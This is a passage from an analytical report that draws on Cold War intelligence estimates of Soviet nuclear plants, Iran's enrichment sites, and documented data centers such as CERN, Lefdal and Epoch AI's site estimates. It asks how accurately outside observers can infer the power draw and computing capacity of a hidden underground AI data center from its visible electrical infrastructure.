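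A later American study, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), lists about 550 MW of capacity at Nizhnyaya Tura and at least 800 MW at Verkhniy Tagil, a station that mainly served the diffusion plant. Together they could generate 1,350 MW. If the complex at Nizhnyaya Tura used 100 MW, up to 1,250 MW could reach Verkh-Neyvinsk. But other stations could add to that, and a 220 kV line could carry some of it on toward Sverdlovsk, so Reeves needed the flows on the lines as well as the capacities of the stations.

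Adding up the capacity of the lines would have given a much less accurate estimate. Reeves found that seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines supplied the Verkh-Neyvinsk complex. If each line had one circuit with the 900 A conductors assumed for the 120 MW example, together they could have carried about 2,100 MW, more than twice his estimate of the plant's power use.

| Site | Reeves's estimate, April 1959 | Range | Result of the July 1959 flight |
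|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW ± 15% | 850–1,150 MW | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW ± 30% | 105–195 MW | Hidden by cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | — | Substation layout correct |

### The check from the air

A U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, made the flight in the last column. Its photographs confirmed that the dots were switches and showed substations at Verkh-Neyvinsk much like those Reeves had deduced. Analysts concluded from the photographs that he had overestimated the plant's power by about 10%. That puts its draw at roughly 910 MW, well inside his range.

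This check was weaker than a meter reading because aerial photographs show equipment, not current. The CIA was comparing one estimate with another, better-informed one, and the true draw could have differed from both. Lowenhaupt also had a stake in the result, since he had pressed a reluctant Reeves to try decoding the picture. He remarks that such confirmation was rare in intelligence work, and a single success that a participant chose to write about is weak evidence of how often such estimates fail.

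The Kyshtym estimate is the closest in size to the 120 MW hall, but analysts could not use the flight to check it. Its percentage uncertainty was twice that of the Verkh-Neyvinsk estimate. Kyshtym got most of its power from one nearby station, with backup from stations in several directions. An error of a few tens of megawatts in those flows is a much larger share of a 150 MW load than of a 1,000 MW one.

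The power estimate did not reveal what the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, was for. Lowenhaupt reports that it turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (2004), adds that it had enriched uranium until the late 1950s. The site was therefore changing its work around the time Reeves was estimating its power, and an estimate of up to 100 MW fit either activity.

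### The search for unexplained power in 1961

By 1961 the United States had photographs from satellites as well as from the U-2. The National Photographic Interpretation Center used both to study the whole Urals grid. It had to map the power supply, trace two lines that the Soviets were reportedly building, and look for new industry south of Sverdlovsk that might explain the area's large power capacity.

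Cloud completely covered the ground between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh-Neyvinsk in the satellite images and hid Kyshtym again. The analysts saw no sign of the two reported lines in the clear areas. They found no significant new industry in the clear areas south of Sverdlovsk and called that search fruitless.

Clouds may have hidden the missing industry, or there may have been none. Power stations can serve customers hundreds of kilometers away, and a government that expects growth builds capacity early. The study estimated that the region had 6,500 MW of generating capacity, with another 3,500 to 4,000 MW planned or under construction. A 120 MW hall would have used less than 2% of the existing capacity. If the region's ordinary consumption was near 6,500 MW and analysts knew it to within 5%, their estimate could have been off by as much as 325 MW, almost three times the hall's draw.

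Two power lines near the town of Arti looked more suspicious. Satellite images showed their routes, probably for 110 kV lines, entering a cloud-covered area from different substations. The edge of the area was visible, and no other possible power line crossed it. There were hints of a chemical industry in or near Arti, but maps showed nothing that needed such a supply. The analysts suggested that the power might have an undisclosed use but did not establish what it was.

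Depending on its conductors, either line could have carried most or all of the power that the hall in the example needs. But the two routes may have been parts of a single line that crossed the district and supplied small towns along the way. To tell whether the lines supplied a secret factory or only ordinary rural customers, the analysts needed a clear picture of the area hidden by cloud. Today, frequent satellite passes and radar images should fill such a gap within weeks.

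Most of the other substations had ordinary explanations. Many fed electrified railroads, and the study often cites a 1957 Soviet passenger timetable for these. At Verkh-Neyvinsk, the study counts seven substations, six serving the diffusion plant and one supplying local industry.

### Known power and unknown efficiency

In 1954 American intelligence had so little evidence on Soviet enrichment that it called this one of the most serious gaps in its knowledge of the nuclear program. By 1965, according to Bukharin, it had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, based on overhead images and analysis of the grid. It still could not confidently estimate how much enriched uranium the plants made, because it did not know how efficiently they used the power.

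The missing figure was the energy needed for each unit of enrichment. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and

output (SWU per year) = average power (kW) × 8,760 hours ÷ energy per SWU (kWh).

Diffusion typically takes about 2,500 kWh per SWU. At that rate, a 910 MW plant produces about 3.2 million SWU a year. If the plant needed 3,500 kWh per SWU, the same power would produce only 2.3 million. An analyst measuring the power supply from outside the plant cannot tell which figure is right, however accurate the measurement.

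The Soviet Union then switched from diffusion to gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning the gas very fast in a tall cylinder, so that the heavier molecules move toward the wall. Modern centrifuges need only about 50 kWh per SWU, a fiftieth as much as diffusion. Early Soviet machines were less efficient but still used far less power than diffusion.

Bukharin describes how American intelligence missed the Soviet shift to centrifuges. A pilot centrifuge plant started up in 1957 at Verkh-Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk), the site Reeves had studied. The first part of a much larger plant followed in 1962, and the whole complex was in full operation by 1964. In an estimate that year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. Nonproarchive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes a secret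 document from September 1969 that mentions Soviet centrifuge experiments only as speculation.

The Soviet government protected the secret partly by not objecting when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project, went home and patented the design in the West. Soviet officials considered this theft, but a complaint would have shown that they valued the technology. Western governments therefore had access to the idea without knowing that the Soviet Union was using it on an industrial scale.

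Better power estimates would probably not have exposed the centrifuges. At 50 kWh per SWU, 18 MW of centrifuges could match the output of the entire 910 MW diffusion plant. That is 2% of the site's draw, well below the 10% error in even a very good estimate like Reeves's. An error that size could have hidden modern centrifuges with five times the diffusion plant's output. The problem is milder for computing, but chips also differ in how much work they do with the same power.

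### The reactors inside the mountain at Zheleznogorsk

The plants in the Urals stood on the surface, but the Soviet Union also built a plutonium complex inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk, on the Yenisei River in Siberia. Work began in 1950. Prisoners built much of it, and more than 27,000 of them were there in 1953. The complex eventually had three underground reactors, the last of which closed in 2010.

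American intelligence at first took the site for a mine. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* recounts that a defector reported in 1951 that trainloads of mining equipment had gone there from the Soviet uranium mines in East Germany. He assumed the equipment was for mining uranium. By 1952 the area's administrative centers had disappeared from an official Soviet list. A German prisoner of war who had worked on the site later passed on rumors of many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels. Mines do not usually need that much concrete, but this was one man's secondhand account.

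A camera balloon recovered in early 1957 had photographed the site. The pictures showed a new city and what looked like a vast mine, and Lowenhaupt now thought that part of the complex might be underground. In August the CIA sent a U-2 to get sharper images, but clouds blocked the view. Although the mountain hid the reactors, the city and years of construction were still visible. Bukharin finds that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that produced plutonium or enriched uranium.

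Electricity use would have been a poor measure of how much plutonium the reactors produced. Plutonium output depends on the heat a reactor generates, while the electricity it uses mostly runs its cooling-water pumps. Some Soviet plutonium reactors, including one at Zheleznogorsk, also generated electricity, so such a site could draw little power from the grid or even supply power to it.

Analysts had more success with heat at another Siberian site, near Tomsk. In 1958 Soviet officials showed a film of a nuclear power station there and claimed that it turned 22% of its heat into electricity. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt explains how he checked the claim by counting cooling towers. According to Soviet technical literature, similar towers at a coal-fired station each removed 200–220 MW of heat. Each reactor produced 100 MW of electricity and seemed to have three working towers, enough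 to remove at least 600 MW of waste heat. This implied an efficiency of about 15%. At the claimed 22%, two towers would have been enough. Experts who had seen the film also thought the reactor was built mainly to make plutonium.

Soviet planners understood that cooling could give a plant away. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, asked to move the planned Kyshtym complex to the shore of a lake. He argued that cooling towers at the original site would produce large clouds of steam, especially in winter, and that a lake could absorb the heat instead. Someone had objected that pilots could use the lake as a landmark. Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape.

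### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan

Iran's enrichment plants are a more recent example of underground industry. At Natanz, the main centrifuge halls were below ground, but much of the electrical equipment was on the surface. Israel attacked the plant on June 13, 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, reported the same day that the plant's electricity infrastructure had been hit. It later told the Security Council that the attack had destroyed a substation, the main power supply building, the emergency power supply and the backup generators.

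World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites* reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said on June 16 that there was no indication of a direct attack on the underground halls, but that the loss of power may have damaged the centrifuges. Centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden power cut can make them vibrate and break as they slow down. JNS's *IAEA: Nearly all 15,000 Natanz centrifuges likely destroyed* reports that Grossi thought the cut had probably ruined most of them. The agency soon found signs in satellite images of direct hits on the halls, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the power cut alone.

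Natanz therefore had the same basic layout as the hall in the example, with its main load underground and a substation in the open, but it needed far less power. If each centrifuge and its share of the cooling drew 0.2 kW, 15,000 of them would draw 3 MW, a fortieth of the hall's load. An ordinary medium-voltage line could deliver that, so no analyst could have inferred the plant's purpose from the size of its power supply.

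Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, was even smaller, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. On the same assumption, they would draw 0.6 MW, less than many hospitals. The United States, Britain and France revealed the site in 2009, about two years before it began enriching uranium, so its centrifuges were not yet drawing any measurable power.

Iran declared a third underground plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had still not seen it by November 2026. The agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The plant needs so little power that a search for large transformers would be unlikely to find it.

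Watching for repairs is more useful at a damaged site. In the Associated Press's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026), Grossi says the agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at the damaged facilities since June 2025. If a 120 MW hall's substation were ruined and not replaced, that would be strong evidence that computing had stopped, unless the hall had another source of power. The same damage would be weaker evidence that a centrifuge plant had stopped, because a few truck-sized diesel generators can produce 3 MW.

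### How a computing hall differs

An AI data center's power use is more like a diffusion plant's than a centrifuge plant's. It needs a lot of electricity and draws it steadily during training, so a good estimate for one day may hold for months. Reeves's method could work for a hidden campus that drew 1,000 MW, which would need several circuits or its own power stations. Verkh-Neyvinsk's draw was about 14% of the Urals' estimated capacity in 1961, and two large stations served it.

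Many data centers are much smaller than the nuclear plants, and an existing grid can supply a 120 MW load without a new power station. If an analyst could match the ±30% that Reeves gave for Kyshtym, the estimate for the hall would run from 84 to 156 MW. The upper figure is close to the 152 MW firm capacity of the hall's three transformers, so months of work on the grid might add little to a clear image of the substation. That work would be much more useful if the transformers were inside the mountain, where an image could not show them.

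Analysts also had far more to look at in the nuclear program. Most of the plants were above ground, and the Soviet Union built ten closed cities to house the program's workers. A data hall doesn't need a city or tens of thousands of workers. It may be more like the program's less conspicuous sites, such as the institutes and factories in Moscow and other large cities that made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew about these in the 1960s.

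Nuclear plants also release material that can identify them. In 1956 the CIA obtained a fur hat from a man who had recently lived in Tomsk, and laboratories found traces of slightly enriched uranium on it. This persuaded Lowenhaupt that the secret site there was enriching uranium, a year before the U-2 photographed it. Computer chips leave no such residue, so an analyst who finds a large underground electrical load has fewer ways to establish its purpose.

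Analysts looking for underground AI data centers may also have less time. Reeves needed eight months to get from the magazine picture to his estimates, and a full history of the power supply to the Urals sites took another year. The delay did little harm because the plants ran for decades. An AI developer could finish a large training run in less than eight months and move the model off the site on a few storage drives.

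## From installed capacity to power draw and computing capacity

An analyst who has rated the line and the transformers knows how much power the hall could receive. The analyst must then estimate how much power the hall actually uses and how much computing that power supports, and each estimate has its own error. Figures that owners and grid operators have published for other sites show how large those errors tend to be.

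### Why capacity exceeds draw

Spare units cause the most predictable gap between installed capacity and power draw. If an owner wants n equal transformers to carry the load with one out of service, the load can be at most (n − 1)/n of the installed capacity. That is half with two transformers, two-thirds with three and 92% with twelve.

Room for growth varies much more, because it depends on plans that may not work out. Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mine on Norway's west coast. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* reports that a connection to the regional 132 kV network raised its supply from 20 MW to 80 MW. In 2026 3i Infrastructure, an investment company buying a majority stake, put the site's operational capacity at 37 MW, with another 43 MW under construction and already contracted to customers. The supply was therefore 2.2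 times the operational capacity, but would equal the site's total capacity once construction ended. ABB, which supplied power equipment, described an earlier plan to grow from 10 MW to 200 MW in about three years.

Halls can also be finished but only partly filled. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from cooling equipment that four buildings on a campus in Inner Mongolia could support 286 MW of IT power, the power that reaches servers and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses a rack occupancy of about 76%, reported for the surrounding development zone. At that occupancy, the estimate falls to 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the four buildings to use once all of them are running.

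Some data centers stay idle long after their power is switched on. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues examined metered loads at 54 data centers and cryptocurrency mines on the Texas grid. Half of the 28 cloud data centers took at least 88 days to begin operating after their power was switched on, and a tenth took nearly three years or more. Only six of the sites were AI data centers. At least half of those began operating immediately, while the slowest took more than two years.

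Power use varies from day to day. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Other loads vary more. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, draws about 200 MW when its accelerators are running and about 80 MW in winter.

Through-traffic, meaning power that crosses a site on its way to other customers, has no typical size. It is zero on a dedicated line like the one in the example, but most of the flow around Dublin. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) explains that the 220 and 400 kV lines there date largely from the 1970s and 1980s and later allowed Ireland to contract more than 2,000 MW of data centers without significant reinforcement. An analyst who attributed those lines' full capacity to the data centers would also be counting capacity that serves the rest of the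 city.

| Cause | Documented case | Capacity ÷ draw |
|---|---|---|
| Spare units | Two to twelve equal transformers | 1.1–2 |
| Room for growth | Lefdal in 2026 | 2.2 |
| Part-filled halls | Horinger, 76% occupancy | 1.3 |
| Varying use | AI data centers, average over time | 1.25–1.7 |
| Varying use | CERN, winter compared with peak | 2.5 |
| Through-traffic | Dedicated line | 1 |
| Through-traffic | Line serving a city | No fixed limit |

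These ratios multiply, although those for growth and part-filled halls partly overlap. A site with three transformers, a supply 2.2 times what its halls need, 76% occupancy and 60% average use would have an installed capacity about 7 times its average draw. For a site with the same three transformers, no other excess capacity and 80% average use, the ratio would be 1.9. With 228 MW of transformers, the average draw could therefore be anywhere from 31 to 122 MW. The hall in the example is full and busy, and its 120 MW draw is near the top of that range, so an observer who applied typical ratios would underestimate its draw.

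### Sites with known capacity and draw

CERN is a good test because its largest machine is underground and its electrical supply is unusually well documented. According to CERN (2011), the French grid supplies the laboratory through a dedicated 400 kV connection, so all the power it carries goes to CERN. The line, installed in the 1970s, runs 35 km to a substation on the European grid.

*Energy activities at CERN* (Sapountzoglou, 2025) includes a network diagram with six transformers on the 400 kV supply, three rated at 90 MVA, two at 110 MVA and one at 220 MVA. Their combined capacity is 710 MVA, or 675 MW at a power factor of 0.95. The firm capacity, which excludes the largest transformer, is 466 MW. Peak draw is about 200 MW, so an analyst who mistook firm capacity for draw would overestimate it by a factor of 2.3. In the example, the same mistake gives an error of only 27%.

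The history of the site explains much of the excess. According to CERN (2001), the 90 MVA units were installed with a 1970s accelerator that draws power in pulses, and the 110 MVA units with a later machine called LEP. LEP closed in 2000, but its transformers are still in the diagram. The equipment also has to handle the peak of each pulse, which a figure for overall consumption averages out. A computing hall with one owner and one purpose should have less of this accumulated capacity, at least in its first years.

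CERN also shows how an analyst could count the same power twice. *EN-EL and LS2* (Cumer, 2014) lists three 70 MVA transformers that step the larger units' 66 kV output down to 18 kV. Adding them to the total would raise the apparent capacity by 30%, although they bring no extra power to the site. The analyst should count only the transformers connected to the incoming voltage.

CERN's redundancy goes beyond a single spare unit. The *LS2 Report* describes how, during a long shutdown of the accelerators, engineers disconnected one of the laboratory's two 400 kV substations for months while the other supplied the whole site. From above, both would have looked like working substations. The newer one also provides a rough check on estimating capacity from substation area. Alpiq, which won the contract to build it, described a 220 MVA transformer on about 1 hectare, or 209 MW per hectare, which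 is within the range calculated earlier for open-air designs.

Lefdal is closer in purpose to the example. A typical 132 kV circuit can deliver up to 240 MW, more than six times the 37 MW in operation. An observer could not narrow that estimate by looking at the transformers, because the operator put the new ones in separate halls deep inside the mountain. In Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, the company's marketing chief says the main reason is protection from intruders and drones. A commercial company with nothing to hide has therefore already built the arrangement that is hardest for an outside analyst to assess.

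In *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025), the Texas grid operator reports that data centers with approved connections totaling 2,805 MW had never drawn more than 1,397 MW, about half. Rosenberg and colleagues find that, among individual sites in their sample with at least four and a half years of operation, peak draw leveled off at 40–50% of the approved connection after about two years. Average daily draw at these sites was only 20–30% of the approved connection.

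These Texas figures need some adjustment to apply to a secret training site. The long-running sites opened before the current generation of AI data centers, and most of the sample is cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining. An approved connection is also a legal limit, which may be lower than the rating of the transformers behind it. Irish figures support the same conclusion. Data Center Dynamics' *Ireland's data centers currently only using 25 percent of energy allotted* reports a comparison of contracts with metered consumption in which more than three-quarters of the allotted power went unused. This comparison has a similar weakness, because contracts can include buildings not yet built.

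At the other extreme, Colossus in Memphis was using 95% of what a new 150 MW substation could provide, if the 142 MW the utility reported was power actually delivered and not just the agreed supply.

| Site | Capacity | Peak draw | Draw as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 466 MW firm | 200 MW | 43% |
| Lefdal, 2026 | 80 MW supply | Up to 37 MW | Up to 46% |
| Texas data centers, early 2025 | 2,805 MW approved | 1,397 MW | 50% |
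| Colossus, new substation, 2025 | 150 MW | 142 MW | 95% |
| The example | 152 MW firm | 120 MW | 79% |

### Estimating the example from outside

An observer outside the 120 MW hall sees only the line and the three transformers. The transformers have lower limits than the line, at 228 MW installed and 152 MW firm, so the estimate starts from them.

Above 152 MW, the failure of one transformer would overload the other two or force the owner to shut down part of the hall. Few owners would plan to run with that risk for months, so 152 MW is a sensible upper limit for normal operation.

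The lower end depends on how much of its firm capacity the site uses, which the observer has to judge. At the calibration sites, peak draw was between 43% and 95% of a capacity roughly comparable to firm capacity. Rounding outward to 40–100% gives a range of 61 to 152 MW. A secret hall is probably in the upper half, since its owner built it for one purpose and a large training run keeps the computers busy. A site would be lower in the range if its owner installed extra transformers at the start to avoid a second round of construction. The observer has no way to tell these cases apart, but can use the geometric mean of the two ends, 96 MW, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.58 either way.

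That calculation assumes the observer has read the transformers' ratings correctly. Suppose the ratings could be wrong by a factor of 1.25, about the error that comes from misjudging a tank's length and width by one pixel each. Independent errors that multiply combine through their logarithms:

√((ln 1.58)² + (ln 1.25)²) ≈ 0.51,

which corresponds to a factor of 1.66. The range widens only slightly, to 58–160 MW. Most of the uncertainty comes from how the owner uses the equipment, so sharper images of the transformers would not help much.

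The true draw, 120 MW, is inside the range and 25% above the middle. The example is hypothetical, so this result does not test the method, and four calibration cases are too few to attach a firm probability to the limits. The range also applies only to a hall known to be running. The Texas data show that a site can have live transformers for two years before its computers start, and its draw could be close to zero during that time.

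If the transformers are underground, an observer can estimate the site's power draw only from the line. The line's firm capacity of 326 MW is the upper limit. The lower end can be estimated from the owner's choice of 220 kV. One 110 kV circuit could deliver 163 MW over the same distance, so an owner who planned for much less than 100 MW would have had little reason to pay for the higher voltage. If the site reached only 40% of a planned 100 MW, it would draw 40 MW, which is the lower end of the range.

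| Evidence | Likely draw while operating | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers visible, ratings known | 61–152 MW | 2.5 |
| Transformers visible, ratings estimated | 58–160 MW | 2.8 |
| Transformers underground, line visible | 40–326 MW | 8 |

The middle of the last range, 114 MW, is closer to the true value than the transformer estimate is, but only by chance. The same line is consistent with a hall drawing 45 MW or one drawing 300 MW, and that difference would matter a great deal to an inspector.

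### How Epoch AI sizes data centers on the surface

An ordinary data center on the surface offers more evidence, and cooling equipment is the most useful part of it. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity is closely related to the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of each unit. An analyst identifies the type of unit, counts the units and calculates

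IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Total facility power is IT power multiplied by another factor, usually 1.2 to 1.4.

For one Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each. A permit gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 MW at the industry standard of 3 gallons per minute per ton of cooling and 4.396 kW per ton. The two figures differ by less than 1%, which confirms the cooling capacity but not the power draw. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building on the campus. Cooling plants also have spare units and room for growth, so their capacity, like installed electrical capacity, can exceed what the building uses.

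Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where another figure was available for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases, so they are an easier test than new ones would be. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building that size.

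If the hall in the example stood on the surface with ordinary cooling, about 92 MW of its 120 MW total would be IT power. A factor of 1.4 either way would give a total of 86 to 168 MW, which is only somewhat narrower than the range of 58–160 MW from the transformers.

The bigger advantage with above-ground data centers is being able to combine several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at Stargate Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, with the highest 37% above the lowest, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. The agreement among the six is reassuring, but less so where two of them may come from the same company's plans.

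Most of these comparisons can't be made for an underground data center. Lefdal doesn't need rows of fans because pumps bring 8°C water from the nearby fjord to heat exchangers inside, according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. A secret site would have no published air permit, and no company would announce how many chips it had installed. Even on the surface, Epoch AI leaves Amazon's standard buildings out of its cooling model because their cooling systems are hard to analyze from above, although each building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

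Building underground also hides signs that a data center is operating. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored ghosts around the fans, which appear when the blades move between a satellite's exposures in different colors. Epoch AI also noted parked cars. The cooling equipment also showed which buildings were likely to contain AI chips. All three zones of the campus have nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left them out. If the halls were inside a mountain, satellite images would not show which held AI chips and which held ordinary storage.

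An inspector who can reach the water outlet could instead determine the hall's power draw by measuring the water's flow and change in temperature, whatever the capacity of the hall's electrical equipment. Removing 120 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2.9 m³ per second. The measurement would miss any heat that left by another route.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

Even an exact figure for power leaves the amount of computing uncertain, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is a peak rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

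The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for seven sites, including *Meta Eagle Mountain* and *CoreWeave Norway*. The last column applies each ratio to the hall in the example, assuming that its 120 MW supports 92 MW of IT power. That share is typical of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, which together have 15,700 MW of IT power out of 20,400 MW in total.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW | In the 120 MW hall |
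|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 | 44,000 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 | 73,000 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | 78,000 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 151,000 | 1,135 | 105,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 | 109,000 |
| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 | 1,214 | 112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | 114,000 |

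Eagle Mountain has 2.4 times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, and Abilene has 2.6 times as much. The difference comes mainly from the chips. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5.

These ratios are not independent measurements. For most sites Epoch AI does not know how many chips there are, so it infers the likely type from who owns the site and when it opened, and then calculates

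number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the network and storage equipment. The ratio will be wrong if the guess about chip type is wrong. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, nearly a fourfold range, even though they could see the campus in detail and knew who made its chips.

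The formula also uses rated power, which working servers seldom reach. An H100's share of its server's rated power is 1.275 kW, and the IT overhead factor of 1.14 raises that to 1.45 kW. On this basis, the example would hold 64,000 H100s, compared with 92,000 at a working power of 1.3 kW per chip, including cooling. An analyst starting from measured draw should use working power, and one starting from installed capacity should use rated power. Mixing them up causes an error of about 40%.

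For an outside observer, uncertainty about the chips adds to the uncertainty about power. If the transformers are visible and the chips could be any of those in the table, combining the errors as before gives roughly 57,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 28,000 to 114,000. If the transformers are underground, the range widens to about 21,000 to 213,000.

Knowing the country narrows this range only if its chip supply is also known. A hall in China full of Huawei chips would be near the bottom of the range, but the same hall with smuggled Nvidia chips would be near the top. The range is likely to widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028, or 402 per MW, slightly fewer than today. It projects that Omaha will reach 904,000 on 395 MW later that year, or 2,289 per MW, as Google adds two buildings with newer chips. Omaha would then have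 5.7 times as much computing capacity per MW as Horinger.

An owner can also replace the chips in an existing hall. At the ratio projected for Omaha, the hall in the example would have about 211,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times as many as at Horinger's current ratio. It would still draw 120 MW through the same line and three transformers.
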